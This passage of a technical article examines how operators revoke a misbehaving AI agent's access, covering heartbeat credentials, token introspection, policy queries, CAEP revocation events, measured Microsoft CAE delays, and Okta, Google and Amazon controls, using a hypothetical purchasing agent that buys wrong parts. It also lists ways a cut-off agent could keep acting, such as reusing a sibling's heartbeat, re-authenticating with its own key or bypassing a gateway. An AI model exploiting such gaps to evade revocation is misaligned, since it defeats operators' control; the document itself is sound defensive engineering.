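The paper's abstract reports that heartbeats shorten the window 90-fold compared with OAuth 2.0. That figure is the 3,600-second lifetime of a one-hour token divided by 40 seconds. The comparison is fair for a company that relies only on one-hour tokens, but OAuth allows shorter ones. The paper also lists five-minute (300-second) certificates, and the gain over those is 7.5-fold.

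Both ratios compare worst cases. On average, an ordinary token has half its life left, while a heartbeat credential always has at least three quarters left because the parent renews it early. Heartbeats therefore cut the average time left about 51-fold compared with a one-hour token and about 4-fold compared with a five-minute one. For the purchasing agent, moving from five-minute tokens to heartbeats would cut the average loss after the revocation order from $500 to about $117. That saving is small next to the $1,600 the agent spends while the manager is noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

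The paper also treats introspection as no faster than waiting for expiry, giving it a window of 15 to 60 minutes, the lifetime of a typical token. But a server that looks up the token on every request can reject it on the first request after revocation. The paper's window would apply if the server could not reach the authorization server and accepted the token anyway, as Deochake assumes, but an operator can configure the server to reject requests instead.

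Deochake presents independence from the network as another advantage, but an ordinary signed token also needs no lookup and still expires during a network failure. The child needs the network to renew that token, but it also needs the network to receive heartbeats. The scheme helps when the child has lost contact with the central authorization server but can still reach its parent.

The clearest advantage may be that renewal takes few resources. With ordinary tokens, the same 40-second limit for 10,000 agents would require the authorization server to check and sign 250 requests a second. A parent signs one heartbeat every ten seconds, however many children it has. It still has to deliver 1,000 copies a second, but these total only about 168 kilobytes per second.

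### What heartbeats do not cover

The scheme can't detect a misbehaving agent, so someone still has to notice the problem and stop the parent. Even that may not be enough. If automatic restart software brings the parent back within 30 seconds with the same key, its children may never lose access, so the operator also has to disable the signing key.

A stolen parent key is the scheme's most serious weakness. Whoever holds the key can keep signing heartbeats after the operator has stopped the real parent, and every server will accept them. The operator must then tell each server that the key is no longer valid, which brings back the propagation delay the scheme was meant to avoid. Deochake recommends keeping the key in secure hardware so that an attacker who takes over the parent's software can't copy it.

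Cutting off one child while its siblings continue is also less secure than the paper suggests. Deochake's method is to stop sending heartbeats to that child. But the parent sends identical heartbeats to all its children, so the excluded child can use a sibling's copy. In one of the proposed delivery methods, agents pass heartbeats to one another, which would make copies easy to get.

The scheme also depends on accurate clocks. When Deochake set a server's clock 30 seconds slow, the window grew from 40 seconds to 70. A fast clock shortens the window and can lock out agents that should have access.

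Lost messages can also stop a healthy agent. In a simulation where one heartbeat in ten went missing, servers wrongly rejected 0.15% of requests. Deochake attributes this low rate to the fact that an agent must miss four heartbeats in a row, but if the losses were independent, that would happen even less often, only 0.01% of the time. If no heartbeats get through, every child stops within about 40 seconds.

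The parent can guard against this by sending heartbeats in advance. But a child that holds ten minutes' worth can keep working for about ten minutes after the parent stops, so the operator faces the same delay as with an ordinary ten-minute token.

Every server must also perform the heartbeat check. Deochake suggests giving the OAuth tokens a long lifetime, such as 24 hours, because the heartbeats will end access much sooner. A server that checks only the token's signature and expiry time would keep accepting it until it expired. If the payment server performed the heartbeat check and the order database did not, a purchasing agent cut off just after receiving its token would stop spending within 40 seconds but could make another 8,640 database writes.

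## How can a service learn that a token is no longer good before it expires?

To stop a revoked agent before its token expires, a payment server needs newer information than the token contains. It can ask the authorization server about the token, ask a policy service about each action, or subscribe to notices the authorization server sends when something changes.

### Querying the authorization server

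Introspection puts the query to the server that issued the token. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, defines the exchange, also known as RFC 7662:

1. The payment server receives a request and sends its access token to the authorization server, along with credentials of its own. Without that second requirement, a stranger could submit guesses until one turned out to be a valid token.
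2. The authorization server checks whether the token has expired, whether anyone has revoked it, and whether it is good at this particular server.
3. The reply contains a field, `active`, that is true or false. For an active token it may also give the scope, the client, the person who authorized it and the expiry time.
4. If `active` is false, the payment server rejects the purchase.

The reply is the same whether a token was revoked, has expired or never existed, and Richer advises against including the reason. The payment server's log therefore can't show whether the manager's order or ordinary expiry stopped the agent.

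Introspection also works for self-contained tokens. A company can keep its signed tokens, let the catalogue server check them locally, and have only the payment server make the extra query.

Richer allows a resource server to store a reply and reuse it, though never past the token's expiry. Suppose the payment server keeps each reply for c seconds. In the worst case, the manager revokes the token just after the server has fetched a reply. The server keeps accepting the token for c seconds, and then the next request triggers a new query, which returns false. The revocation window is therefore at most c seconds plus the fraction of a second that a reply takes to arrive, however long the token lasts. As with token lifetimes, the average is half the worst case.

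With a five-minute cache, the purchasing agent could make up to 19 more purchases after the order, for $950. With a one-minute cache, it could make three, for $150. A ten-second cache has no effect on payments, because the agent pays every fifteen seconds and each stored reply expires before the next purchase. The server makes a new query for each purchase, so the first purchase after the revocation fails.

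For 10,000 such agents, the payment server would make 667 queries a second without a cache, 167 with a one-minute cache and 33 with a five-minute one. Tokens lasting one or five minutes would need as many renewals as a cache of the same duration needs queries, and the worst-case losses would be nearly the same. With caching, though, each server sets its own delay, so the payment server can use a one-minute cache and the catalogue server a one-hour cache without changing the tokens.

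Checking tokens with the authorization server is vulnerable to outages there. During an outage, a payment server that receives reference tokens can't verify them, so it has to reject purchases once its cached replies run out. With self-contained tokens, it could fall back on checking the signature and expiry time. Purchases would continue, but a revoked agent could keep buying too, and anyone able to block the query could trigger the fallback deliberately.

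### Querying a policy service about each action

Introspection gives the payment server information about the token. To control individual purchases, the server needs an answer about the purchase itself.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains several identity standards, published a common format for such queries in January 2026. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, the main product of the foundation's AuthZEN working group, separate the *policy decision point*, a service that decides, from the *policy enforcement point*, the program that sends the query and acts on the result. For one purchase, the payment server would send:

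- a subject, which is the agent's type and identifier;
- an action, such as `create_payment`, with properties such as the amount;
- a resource, here the supplier's account;
- optionally a context, such as the time of day.

The reply is a decision, either true or false, sometimes with reasons. If it is false, the payment must not go ahead. An operator can edit the policy to stop all payments, only those over $20, or only those to one supplier, without anyone issuing a new token.

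How soon the edit takes effect depends on how current the decision service's data is. Gazitt and colleagues don't specify how policy is stored or updated. If the decision service's copies lag, as those of the large cloud services do, a payment can still go through after the edit, even though the payment server made a fresh query.

The interface also accepts several queries in one message, with an option to stop at the first refusal. The purchasing agent's software could check the database write and the payment together before starting either. That would make the agent less likely to record an order and then find it can't pay, though the policy could still change between the check and the payment.

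The decision service has to accept whatever the enforcement point reports. If the agent's host program reports a $500 payment as $50, the service will approve it. The check therefore belongs in the payment tool's server, or in a gateway that the agent can't alter.

A refusal need not end the job. *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft from June, proposes a way to pass certain refusals to an approver. The enforcement point submits a request, receives a handle for tracking it, and waits, for days if necessary. Even after approval, the enforcement point has to query the decision service again before the payment can go through, and that query can still return false if the operator has cut the agent off in the meantime.

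This requires one query per action, or 667 a second for 10,000 agents that each make a payment every fifteen seconds. Storing decisions avoids fewer queries than storing introspection replies, because each decision covers a particular amount and supplier. The delay hardly matters for a single agent, since a live lookup takes a fraction of a second and the agent's payments are fifteen seconds apart.

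### Subscribing to notices

Both kinds of query use resources on every purchase, and nearly every time, nothing has changed. The authorization server would use fewer resources if it sent a message only when it revoked something.

The OpenID Foundation approved a standard for such messages in September 2025. Its Shared Signals Framework covers how they are delivered, CAEP defines events for changes during a session, and a companion profile defines events for changes to accounts. Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing* lists Apple, IBM and Okta among the companies that had already adopted the protocols.

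Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues (2025), in *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0*, use five terms:

- The *transmitter* sends events. In the example it is the authorization server.
- The *receiver* accepts them. Here it is the payment tool's server.
- A *stream* is the channel that the two have set up.
- The *subject* is the person, program, device or session that an event concerns.
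- A *security event token*, or SET, is the event itself.

A SET has the same signed format as many access tokens, but it doesn't grant access. To prevent confusion between the two, the framework says a SET must carry a label marking it as an event and must not include the usual expiry field.

Setting up a stream takes several steps, and some can go wrong quietly:

1. The payment server downloads the transmitter's configuration from a standard web address. It lists the delivery methods and the location of the transmitter's public keys.
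2. The payment server requests a stream and names the event types it wants.
3. The transmitter replies with the types it will actually send. That list can be shorter than the request, with no error, so someone should confirm that session revocations are on it.
4. Some transmitters include every subject by default. Others include none until the receiver adds them one by one, and a transmitter may ignore such a request while returning a success code.

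If a stream only sends events about agents that have been added to it, the payment server will receive no events about a new agent that nobody has added. The omission will go unnoticed until someone tries to revoke the agent's access.

### Delivery, acknowledgment and verification

A transmitter can push events to a receiver, or the receiver can poll for them. *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* (Backman, Jones and colleagues) specifies that the transmitter sends each SET to a web address the receiver chose. The receiver checks the signature, the issuer and the intended recipient, stores the SET, and immediately replies with the code 202. It should leave all further work until after that reply, so a 202 does not show that the receiver has acted on the event.

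If the transmitter gets no reply, it can't tell whether the SET arrived. The standard leaves the retry policy to the transmitter's implementer. Sending a SET twice is harmless, because the receiver has to respond as if it were new. But once the receiver has sent a 202, it can't count on getting another copy, so it needs to store the SET where it will survive a restart.

Polling suits a server behind a firewall that can't accept incoming connections. *Poll-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* (Backman, Jones and colleagues) has the receiver request events. By default, the transmitter holds each request open until it has an event or a time limit passes, which is nearly as fast as a push. Polling every 30 seconds for an immediate reply can add as much as 30 seconds of delay, or $100 of purchases. Each later request lists the identifiers of the SETs that the receiver has accepted.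 The transmitter may discard events that go uncollected for too long.

Push delivery carries one Security Event Token (SET) per request, so cutting off 10,000 agents that each use three servers could take 30,000 requests. *Push-Based Delivery For Multiple Security Event Tokens (SET) Using HTTP* (Deshpande and Parecki, 2026), a draft from May, would let one request carry several SETs.

A quiet stream may mean that nothing has happened or that the connection is broken. To find out, the receiver can request a *verification event* that contains a string of its choosing. The transmitter sends the string back over the stream itself, and its arrival shows that delivery works. A payment server that did this every minute could detect a broken stream in little more than a minute, and one request would cover every agent on the stream. If it also rejected payments until the stream recovered, the stream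 would work like a lease. The framework doesn't require either precaution, and a successful verification doesn't show that every earlier event got through.

The transmitter can also pause or disable a stream after notifying the receiver. During a pause it should hold events for later, though it may drop some, and it holds none while the stream is disabled. Tulshibagwale and colleagues also allow a transmitter to pause, disable or delete a stream after a period of inactivity. On a push stream, accepting events doesn't count as activity, so the receiver has to call one of the stream's management addresses. Regular verification requests count, so a payment server that never verifies its stream is also more likely to lose it.

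### The eight CAEP events

*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, August 29, 2025) defines eight event types. It covers "human or robotic users," which includes agents, but most of the events fit people who sign in on phones and laptops. The last column below is an interpretation of how the events apply to the purchasing agent.

| Event | What it reports | Possible meaning for the purchasing agent |
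|---|---|---|
| `session-revoked` | A session has ended early | The manager has stopped the run |
| `token-claims-change` | A value inside a token has changed, with the new value | The agent's role is now read-only |
| `credential-change` | Someone has created, updated, revoked or deleted a password, certificate or similar credential | An administrator has revoked the agent's certificate |
| `assurance-level-change` | A user's sign-in method has become stronger or weaker | The manager has signed in elsewhere with a stronger method |
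| `device-compliance-change` | A device has started or stopped meeting company rules | The machine that runs the agent has failed a security check |
| `session-established` | The transmitter has started a session | A restarted copy of the agent has signed in |
| `session-presented` | The transmitter has seen a session in use | The agent is active at another service |
| `risk-level-change` | Estimated risk is now low, medium or high | Monitoring software has rated the agent high-risk |

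Which of these should lead to a cut is a separate question from how the news travels.

### One revocation, field by field

Suppose the manager orders the agent's session closed at 9:08:00 a.m. and the authorization server writes a `session-revoked` event two seconds later. The SET that reaches the payment server contains these fields:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The authorization server's address | Must match the issuer recorded for the stream |
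| `jti` | A unique identifier for this SET | Lets the receiver acknowledge it and recognize duplicates |
| `iat` | 9:08:02, in seconds since 1970 | Time of issue |
| `aud` | The payment server's address | Identifies the intended receiver |
| `txn` | An identifier for the underlying cause | Links this SET to others with the same cause |
| `sub_id` | The session, the agent's account and the company | Identifies whose access has ended |
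| `events` | One entry, named by the web address of the `session-revoked` type | States what happened and holds the four fields below |
| `event_timestamp` | 9:08:00 | Time of the revocation itself |
| `initiating_entity` | `admin` | Could also be `user`, `policy` or `system` |
| `reason_admin` | "Ordering wrong parts" | Explanation for the log |
| `reason_user` | "Your purchasing session has ended" | Message to display to a user |

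The payment server can compare the two times to work out how late the notice is. They are 168 seconds apart in a sample event in the CAEP text, which only illustrates the format, but a real delay of that length would cost $560. The server can also use `event_timestamp` to list every purchase it accepted after 9:08:00, all of which relied on authority the manager had already withdrawn.

The `sub_id` field determines how much the revocation covers. Each part of the field narrows the scope, and a missing part matches any value. If the authorization server left out the session identifier, the event would apply to every session of the agent's account, including other purchasing jobs that had no problems.

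The event doesn't alter the agent's access token, so the payment server has to keep its own list of ended sessions and check each incoming token against it. The check is local and fast, and the server can delete an entry once every token from that session has expired. This method works only if the token contains an identifier that the server can match to the one in the event.

### What CAEP leaves open

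CAEP does not require the payment server to stop the purchases. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let each deployment decide whether an event is only information or requires enforcement, and Backman and colleagues write that "SETs are not commands." The foundation's page on its *Shared Signals Working Group* likewise leaves the choice of security measures to the receiver. This is reasonable between separate companies, since a bank is unlikely to let an outside identity provider freeze accounts at will. An operator that depends on an outside payment service should therefore get a written commitment on how the service will respond to `session-revoked`. The operator can configure the response on its own servers.

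If a notice is lost, the agent keeps its access until the token expires. With a one-hour token, that could cost another $12,000. Longer-lived tokens need fewer renewals, which makes them attractive when notices are reliable, but they also make each lost notice more expensive.

The sender and receiver of an event must also identify its subject in the same way, which is harder when an agent acts for a person. The manager might want to end this agent's work for her, all of its work for anyone, or everything any program does in her name. An event that names only the manager could end her own browser session along with the agent's.

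Naming both the manager and the agent in one event is possible but awkward. The framework has separate fields for a user and an application, yet it requires all the parts of a subject to describe the same entity. A person and an agent are separate entities, so the pair meets this requirement only if it is treated as describing a single session. Suppose the authorization server sends such a pair and the payment server's software can't process the application part. If the authorization server has marked that part as critical, the payment server must discard the event, and the purchases continue. Otherwise, the payment server need only make its best effort to process the event, and it may match on the manager alone and end all her sessions.

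The working group discussed the problem in September, under the heading "CAEP Agentic bindings" in the OpenID Foundation's *Call notes* (2025). One participant wanted to know both which agent did the work and whom it was for. Another distinguished agents that act for someone from agents that act on their own. *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft on agent identity, requires systems to preserve the user's identity in authorization decisions and audit records when an agent acts for that user. A payment server that follows the draft would at least have both the user's and the agent's identifiers on file when an event arrived.

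### What products must support in common

CAEP has eight events and many options, so two products can both comply with it and still fail to work together. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale and Deshpande, 2026), a February draft, sets a common minimum. All subjects are in the stream from the start, so no one can forget to add an agent. Every event must have a specified type of signature, and a `session-revoked` event must include an explanation for administrators.

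For ordinary events, the profile requires support for two ways to identify a subject: an email address, or an issuer's address plus an account identifier. CAEP's examples use free-form identifiers for sessions, but the profile requires support for these only in verification events. A product that meets only the minimum can therefore identify an account, but perhaps not a single session of that account. An operator can work around this by giving each agent its own account, so that an event can identify the agent without involving the manager.

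The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* centers on `session-revoked` and `credential-change`. The February draft also has a use case for `device-compliance-change`, and the introduction to the July version (2026) lists all three events. A product can comply by supporting only some of the use cases.

An operator may want to remove one right and leave the rest. `session-revoked` has no field for removing only some rights, and `credential-change` reports changes to the credential, not to what it permits. `token-claims-change` is the natural choice because it could report a narrower scope, but the February draft has no use case for it. Two compliant products may therefore have no shared way to communicate a reduction in rights unless their owners arrange and test one.

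The purchasing agent can get around this because it uses a separate server for each kind of work. The authorization server could send `session-revoked` to the payment server alone, and the agent could still read the catalogue and write to the database. This works only if the servers are divided in the same way as the rights. It would not help if one server handled both refunds and purchases and the manager wanted to stop only purchases.

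### Comparing the three routes

A payment server can also combine these methods. It could store introspection replies for five minutes and delete them sooner if a relevant event arrived. Most revocations would take effect within seconds, and if an event were lost, the server would accept the revoked token for at most five more minutes rather than until it expired. The table shows each method on its own, for 10,000 agents that each make four payments a minute.

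| Route | Worst-case delay | Load | Behavior in an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection with a cache of c seconds | c seconds | 667 queries a second with no cache, 167 with c = 60 | Reference tokens fail once stored replies run out. Self-contained tokens can fall back on signature and expiry, which restores the full delay. |
| Policy query for each action | The lag in the policy service's own data | 667 queries a second | The payment server gets no decision. It either stops all payments or lets revoked agents continue. |
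| CAEP events | Delivery and processing time if the event arrives, the token's remaining life if it doesn't | One notice per revocation at each server, plus occasional verification | Payments continue, including those of revoked agents, until the stream recovers and delivers the held events or the tokens expire. |

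## How fast and how complete is continuous access evaluation in practice?

CAEP lets each service decide how to respond to a revocation notice, so the speed of a cutoff depends on the product. Microsoft's version, continuous access evaluation (CAE), is a useful case because outside researchers have timed it. Microsoft based CAE on CAEP and released it to all customers of Entra, its identity service, in January 2022.

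Entra offers few other ways to cancel an access token early. It lacks OAuth's revocation and introspection endpoints, according to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)*, a September 2026 report by the German security company ERNW. Microsoft considers an introspection query on every request too resource-intensive at its scale. After an administrator revokes a user's sessions, an ordinary access token can keep working for up to 90 minutes, long enough for the purchasing agent to spend $18,000.

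### From the order to the rejected request

Microsoft describes what happens when an administrator revokes a user's sessions. Suppose the purchasing agent works under the manager's account and the payment service takes part in CAE:

1. The agent's host program sends Entra a refresh token and declares that it can handle a claims challenge. Entra returns an access token.
2. The administrator revokes all the manager's refresh tokens, and Entra sends a revocation event to the payment service.
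3. The agent attempts another purchase with its unexpired access token. The payment service validates the token, looks for revocation events about the manager, and finds one.
4. The service rejects the purchase with the code 401 and a claims challenge, which tells the client to get a new token.
5. The host program ignores its stored token and returns to Entra with its refresh token and the challenge.
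6. Entra checks every condition again and, in this case, asks the manager to sign in.

The challenge exists because clients normally store an access token and reuse it until it expires. A client that can't handle the challenge may keep sending the rejected token. This doesn't harm security, but the agent stays blocked even after the operator wants it to resume work.

Step 4 ends the agent's access, and step 6 determines whether the agent can regain it. Entra can ask a person to sign in again, but an agent with its own key just presents the key. If the key is still valid and no policy blocks the agent, Entra can issue another token and the purchases resume.

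Entra sends events to services in five cases: an administrator deletes or disables an account, someone changes its password, someone turns on multifactor authentication for it, an administrator revokes its refresh tokens, or Microsoft's monitoring rates the user as high-risk. Services report to Entra when a client's network address changes.

### Why the tokens can last 28 hours

Microsoft argues that the 28-hour tokens of CAE sessions make applications more stable without weakening security, because events and policy checks now determine when access ends. Graslie goes further in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*, arguing that a long token the issuer can cancel is safer than a short one it can't. Clients that can't handle a claims challenge never get the long token, so they are no worse off.

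Using 28-hour tokens with revocation notices gives less average exposure than using ordinary one-hour tokens only if the notices rarely fail. When access is revoked, a one-hour token has 30 minutes left on average and a 28-hour token has 14 hours left. If a successful notice takes five minutes to work and a fraction p of notices fail, the average exposure with 28-hour tokens is 5(1 − p) + 840p minutes, which is less than 30 minutes only if p is below about 3%. With faster notices, the limit rises to about 3.5%. ERNW measured how long notices took but not how often they failed.

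A company could also combine CAE with one-hour tokens. A failed notice would then cost the purchasing agent's owner $6,000 on average, compared with $168,000 for a 28-hour token. The events provide the fast cutoff, and the long lifetime only adds stability. Administrators can get this combination for human users by setting any sign-in frequency in an access policy. ERNW confirmed an earlier finding by the researcher Fabian Bader that this brings the token lifetime back to 60 to 90 minutes.

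Long-lived tokens also give an undetected thief more time. A stolen one-hour token soon expires on its own, but a stolen 28-hour token can work for most of a day if no event triggers its revocation. This risk is limited, since only 7 of the services ERNW examined issued tokens with the extended lifetime.

Microsoft says CAE sessions ignore any token lifetime administrators configure. If an operator had shortened the lifetime of the purchasing agent's tokens, turning on CAE could therefore lengthen it.

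### The ERNW timing tests

ERNW timed the four services it found listed in Microsoft's documentation: SharePoint Online for files, Teams for chat and meetings, Exchange Online for email, and Microsoft Graph, an interface that programs use to access data across Microsoft's services. For each of eight kinds of event, the testers sent a request every ten seconds until the service returned a 401. They tested each combination of service and event three times, for 96 runs.

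The last column below shows what the purchasing agent would spend if its payment service cut it off at the same speed.

| Service or event | Time until rejection | Spending in that time |
|---|---|---|
| SharePoint and Teams, most events | 10 to 40 seconds | $33 to $133 |
| Exchange, most events | Often up to 5 minutes | Up to $1,000 |
| Graph | A few seconds to several minutes, even for the same event | From a few dollars to several hundred or more |
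| High user risk, any service | Often 2 to 5 minutes | $400 to $1,000 |
| Request from a forbidden network, any service | 0 seconds in every run | $0 |

These results fit Microsoft's warning that an event may take up to 15 minutes to arrive, a delay that would cost $3,000. But three runs are too few to show how slow the worst cases are. If the runs of a given test are alike, a fourth run has a one-in-four chance of taking longer than any of the first three. Because of the ten-second interval, a recorded delay of ten seconds could also have been almost zero. ERNW describes the figures as a guide to typical behavior, not guaranteed values.

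For high user risk, most of the delay comes before Entra notifies the services, because Microsoft's monitoring first has to calculate the risk score. ERNW's account implies that SharePoint acted on high risk, though Microsoft says SharePoint doesn't support that event. ERNW doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Services enforce existing network rules immediately because each one holds a copy of the list of allowed addresses and checks the sender's address on every request, without waiting for a message. A change to the rules can take up to a day to reach a service.

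Entra can also suspend the network check. A company's traffic often reaches Entra and the service by different routes, so it may reach Entra from an allowed address and the service from a forbidden one. By default, Entra then issues a one-hour token that suspends the address check at that service. Microsoft offers a strict mode without this exception, which suits companies with stable networks. An agent in a data center with a few fixed addresses is a better candidate for it than a worker who travels.

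In an earlier test, Bader compared CAE tokens with ordinary ones on Graph in 15 scenarios, running each once. Graph sometimes rejected the ordinary tokens early too, for example after an administrator had deleted or disabled the account. The 90-minute figure is therefore a maximum for ordinary tokens.

### How many services take part

ERNW tested CAE coverage by checking for a marker inside access tokens. A client that can handle claims challenges indicates this when it requests a token. If the service that the token is for supports CAE, the token comes back with a matching marker. The testers signed in through five of Microsoft's own client programs and ran a script that requested a token for every Microsoft service on a public list.

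Entra issued tokens for 780 services. The tokens for 40 of these were encrypted and could not be read. Only 33 of the other 740 services, about 4.5%, had tokens that contained the marker. These included the four services in the timing tests, as well as Dataverse (a business database), Power BI (a reporting service), and Azure DevOps (which stores code and builds software).

Counting every service equally understates the protection for office work, much of which passes through those four services. The gaps in support are more worrying for agents. ERNW found no sign of support in Azure Resource Manager, which customers use to create and delete cloud resources, or in Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and keys. An agent with access to either can do more lasting damage than one that reads email.

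Coverage is growing slowly. In *Real-Time Security with Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) comes to Azure DevOps*, Wong (2025) announced support in Azure DevOps in August 2025, with rollout to all customers due that December. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) dates support in Power Platform, Microsoft's tools for building business applications, to August 2026.

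Even when a service supports CAE, the client must request a CAE token each time. ERNW saw Microsoft's own programs regularly request ordinary tokens for services that support CAE. Neither Entra nor the service requires a CAE token, so someone with a stolen refresh token can request an ordinary access token, which CAE events don't revoke.

An operator has an easier task than a company hunting a thief, because the operator can read the agent's code to check that it requests CAE tokens. Entra's sign-in logs also record whether the agent received one. An Office 365 IT Pros article reports that 30 days of logs for one small organization contained 38 sign-ins with CAE tokens, to just three applications.

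The Shared Signals Framework is an open standard, but ERNW found no public interface through which services outside Microsoft, including a customer's own, could subscribe to Entra's events. If the purchasing agent kept its orders in Dataverse and paid through a server the company had written itself, revoking the manager's sessions could stop the database writes within minutes while the purchases continued until the token expired.

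The only workaround ERNW identified is Global Secure Access, a Microsoft product that routes a company's traffic through Microsoft's network. Entra can revoke the token a client needs to enter that network, which indirectly protects whatever is behind it. This helps only if the payment server refuses connections by any other route.

Microsoft says CAE doesn't support guest accounts, so a contractor's agent that works through one may keep its access until its token expires. Removing a role or group membership from an account isn't on CAE's list of events, and ERNW didn't test whether services notice such a change before the token expires. Turning on multifactor authentication is on the list, but only when done through an older per-account setting that Microsoft no longer recommends.

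### Software with its own identity

So far the agent has borrowed a person's account. Many agents sign in as themselves, and for them the protection is much thinner. Entra represents an application by an account called a *service principal*. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* limits CAE for such accounts in several ways:

- Microsoft Graph is the only service that takes part.
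- The application must be a line-of-business application, meaning one that a company builds for its own use.
- Only three events count: an administrator disables the service principal, an administrator deletes it, or Microsoft's monitoring rates it as high-risk.
- Managed identities are excluded. These are accounts whose credentials Azure looks after, so that developers never have to handle a secret.

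The exclusion of managed identities is awkward for agents. Managed identities keep secrets away from the program, which is good practice, but a company that uses them can't cancel their tokens through CAE.

Microsoft publicized the feature on August 26, 2026, in the blog post *Instant revocation of service principal bearer tokens with CAE* (2026), but it seems that mainly the instructions have changed. *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026), Collab365 Spaces' summary of the new guidance, still lists Graph as the only service and the same three triggers. It describes the supported applications as "single-tenant," meaning that they belong to one organization. Applications must still request CAE tokens, which Graph can stop accepting within minutes rather than after 60 to 90 minutes.

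Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* also describes a command that lets an administrator mark a service principal as compromised. According to the post, this counts as a CAE event, so Entra revokes the application's access. Unless a separate access policy blocks high-risk applications from signing in again, the agent could probably answer the claims challenge with its own key and get a new token. Microsoft says creating such a policy requires an additional license, so an operator should buy the license and write the policy before an emergency.

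Continuous access evaluation could help an agent that places its orders by email through Microsoft Graph, but it would not help the purchasing agent, which uses separate database and payment servers.

### Accounts made for AI agents

Microsoft has since created a distinct kind of account for AI agents, the *agent identity*. Its documentation on access policies for agents describes three ways an agent can reach a protected service. The method used determines whose identity the token carries, and therefore whose access an operator has to revoke.

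An agent acting on behalf of a user gets a token that names the user. Access policies then apply to the user, and revoking the user's sessions to stop the agent would also sign the user out. Acting only against the agent's own record, its service principal, may not be enough. *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* describes a 2024 test with Graph Explorer, a Microsoft tool for trying out requests. Michev deleted the tool's service principal and could still make requests, although blocking the user did eventually stop the token from working. Microsoft may have changed this since.

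An agent acting *as an application* gets a token in its own name. For these agents, Microsoft says that Entra evaluates its policies when it issues or renews a token, and that "some resources" also support CAE for specific events, but Microsoft doesn't name the resources or events.

An agent can also have *its own user account*, with a mailbox. Microsoft says such an account works like any other user account. If that includes CAE, this agent would be the easiest of the three to cut off, because the user events would reach SharePoint, Teams and Exchange without affecting anyone else.

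According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, an administrator can disable one agent, disable the blueprint from which a group of agents derives, or block every agent in the organization. Microsoft says that disabling an agent blocks its access and stops Entra from issuing it tokens, but the guide doesn't specify how long a token already in use will last. Until it does, an operator should assume that the token may work until it expires. Microsoft also warns that blocking all agents can break its own products and push teams toward ordinary application accounts, which are harder to see.

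Microsoft says two of the user controls described above, location conditions and sign-in frequency, don't apply to agent identities. Location conditions provide the instant network check, and sign-in frequency brings 28-hour tokens back to the normal lifetime. Ordinary service principals do get location checks under CAE, so an agent can lose that protection when its owner moves it to an agent identity. Microsoft offers some network controls for agents through a separate product, Entra Internet Access.

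None of these controls affects an agent that uses an API key, because Entra never sees the request.

### What Okta, Google and Amazon provide

Okta, another large identity provider, has changed its description of how it revokes agents' access during 2026. In one announcement, it promised that it could "instantly revoke all access tokens" of an agent that strays from its task. According to an Okta support article, however, an administrator using this "kill switch" must manually disable the agent's record, the linked application and the associated authorization server. Tokens already issued remain valid until they expire, unless the administrator also revokes them.

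Okta also limits how far an operator can shorten that wait. It says access tokens, including those for agents, must last at least five minutes. With the shortest tokens, the purchasing agent could spend up to another $1,000 after the administrator had finished all three steps.

The newer design puts a gateway between agents and the tools they use. Okta (2026) announced one, Agent Gateway, in July. Okta says that deactivating an agent that connects through the gateway also blocks requests with unexpired tokens. Reactivating the agent doesn't restore the old token, so it has to authenticate again. Releasebot's *Okta Identity Engine Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reprints Okta's notices, lists the feature's release to customers' preview environments on December 2 and describes the cutoff as usually taking seconds. That is Okta's own description, without repeated measurements like those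 ERNW made for Microsoft.

The gateway can also provide evidence that a revocation worked, which Google's console could not do for deleted keys. Since November, the gateway has logged an event whenever it refuses a request from an agent that was deactivated after receiving its token from Okta (Okta, 2026). If the purchasing agent keeps trying to buy parts, the manager will see the refusals. If no events appear, the agent may have stopped, or it may be reaching the payment server by a route that bypasses the gateway.

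For Google and Amazon, the relevant figures are for ordinary cloud credentials, which an agent can use like any other program. Both companies issue the credentials and run the servers that check them, so the agent doesn't need to request a special kind of token. The table compares what operators can expect from each.

| Credential | What the operator does | What happens to existing access | Where this applies |
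|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, user account | Revokes the user's sessions | Ends in seconds to minutes | Services with CAE, if the client asked for it |
| Microsoft, service principal | Disables, deletes or marks it as compromised | Ends within minutes | Microsoft Graph only |
| Microsoft, agent identity | Disables the agent | Not specified for tokens already issued | Services that rely on Entra |
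| Okta, no gateway | Disables three records | Lasts until expiry unless revoked separately | Services that accept Okta's tokens |
| Okta, Agent Gateway | Deactivates the agent | Ends, usually within seconds | Requests through the gateway |
| Google service account key | Deletes the key | Ended in about 5 seconds in tests | Google's services |
| Amazon access key | Deletes the key | Ended in about 4 seconds in tests | Amazon's services |

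In all the fast results, one company controls both the revocation and the server that enforces it. A payment server that the purchasing company wrote itself meets this condition only if the company builds the check into the server or puts a gateway in front of it. The gateway has to be the only way in, because an agent with a separate API key for the payment server could bypass it.

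## What should trigger a cut in an agent's access?

Microsoft and Okta can cut off some agents within seconds or minutes, but only after a person or a program gives the order. In the running example, the manager takes eight minutes to give it, and the agent spends $1,600 meanwhile. Software could react sooner if the operator specified in advance which events should reduce the agent's access. Two bodies of research from the 2000s deal with this problem, but they had human users in mind and need some adjustment for agents.

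### Weighing risk against need

*Risk-adaptive access control* bases each decision on an estimate of current risk and on how badly the requester needs access. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2004 report by JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government. McGraw (2009) presented the National Security Agency's version in *Risk Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*.

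The original aim was to loosen access. Military systems refused classified information to anyone without the right clearance, even when a commander might reasonably decide that troops under fire needed it. Older rules used "need to know" only to restrict access. In the new model, a strong enough need could justify a risk that would normally be unacceptable.

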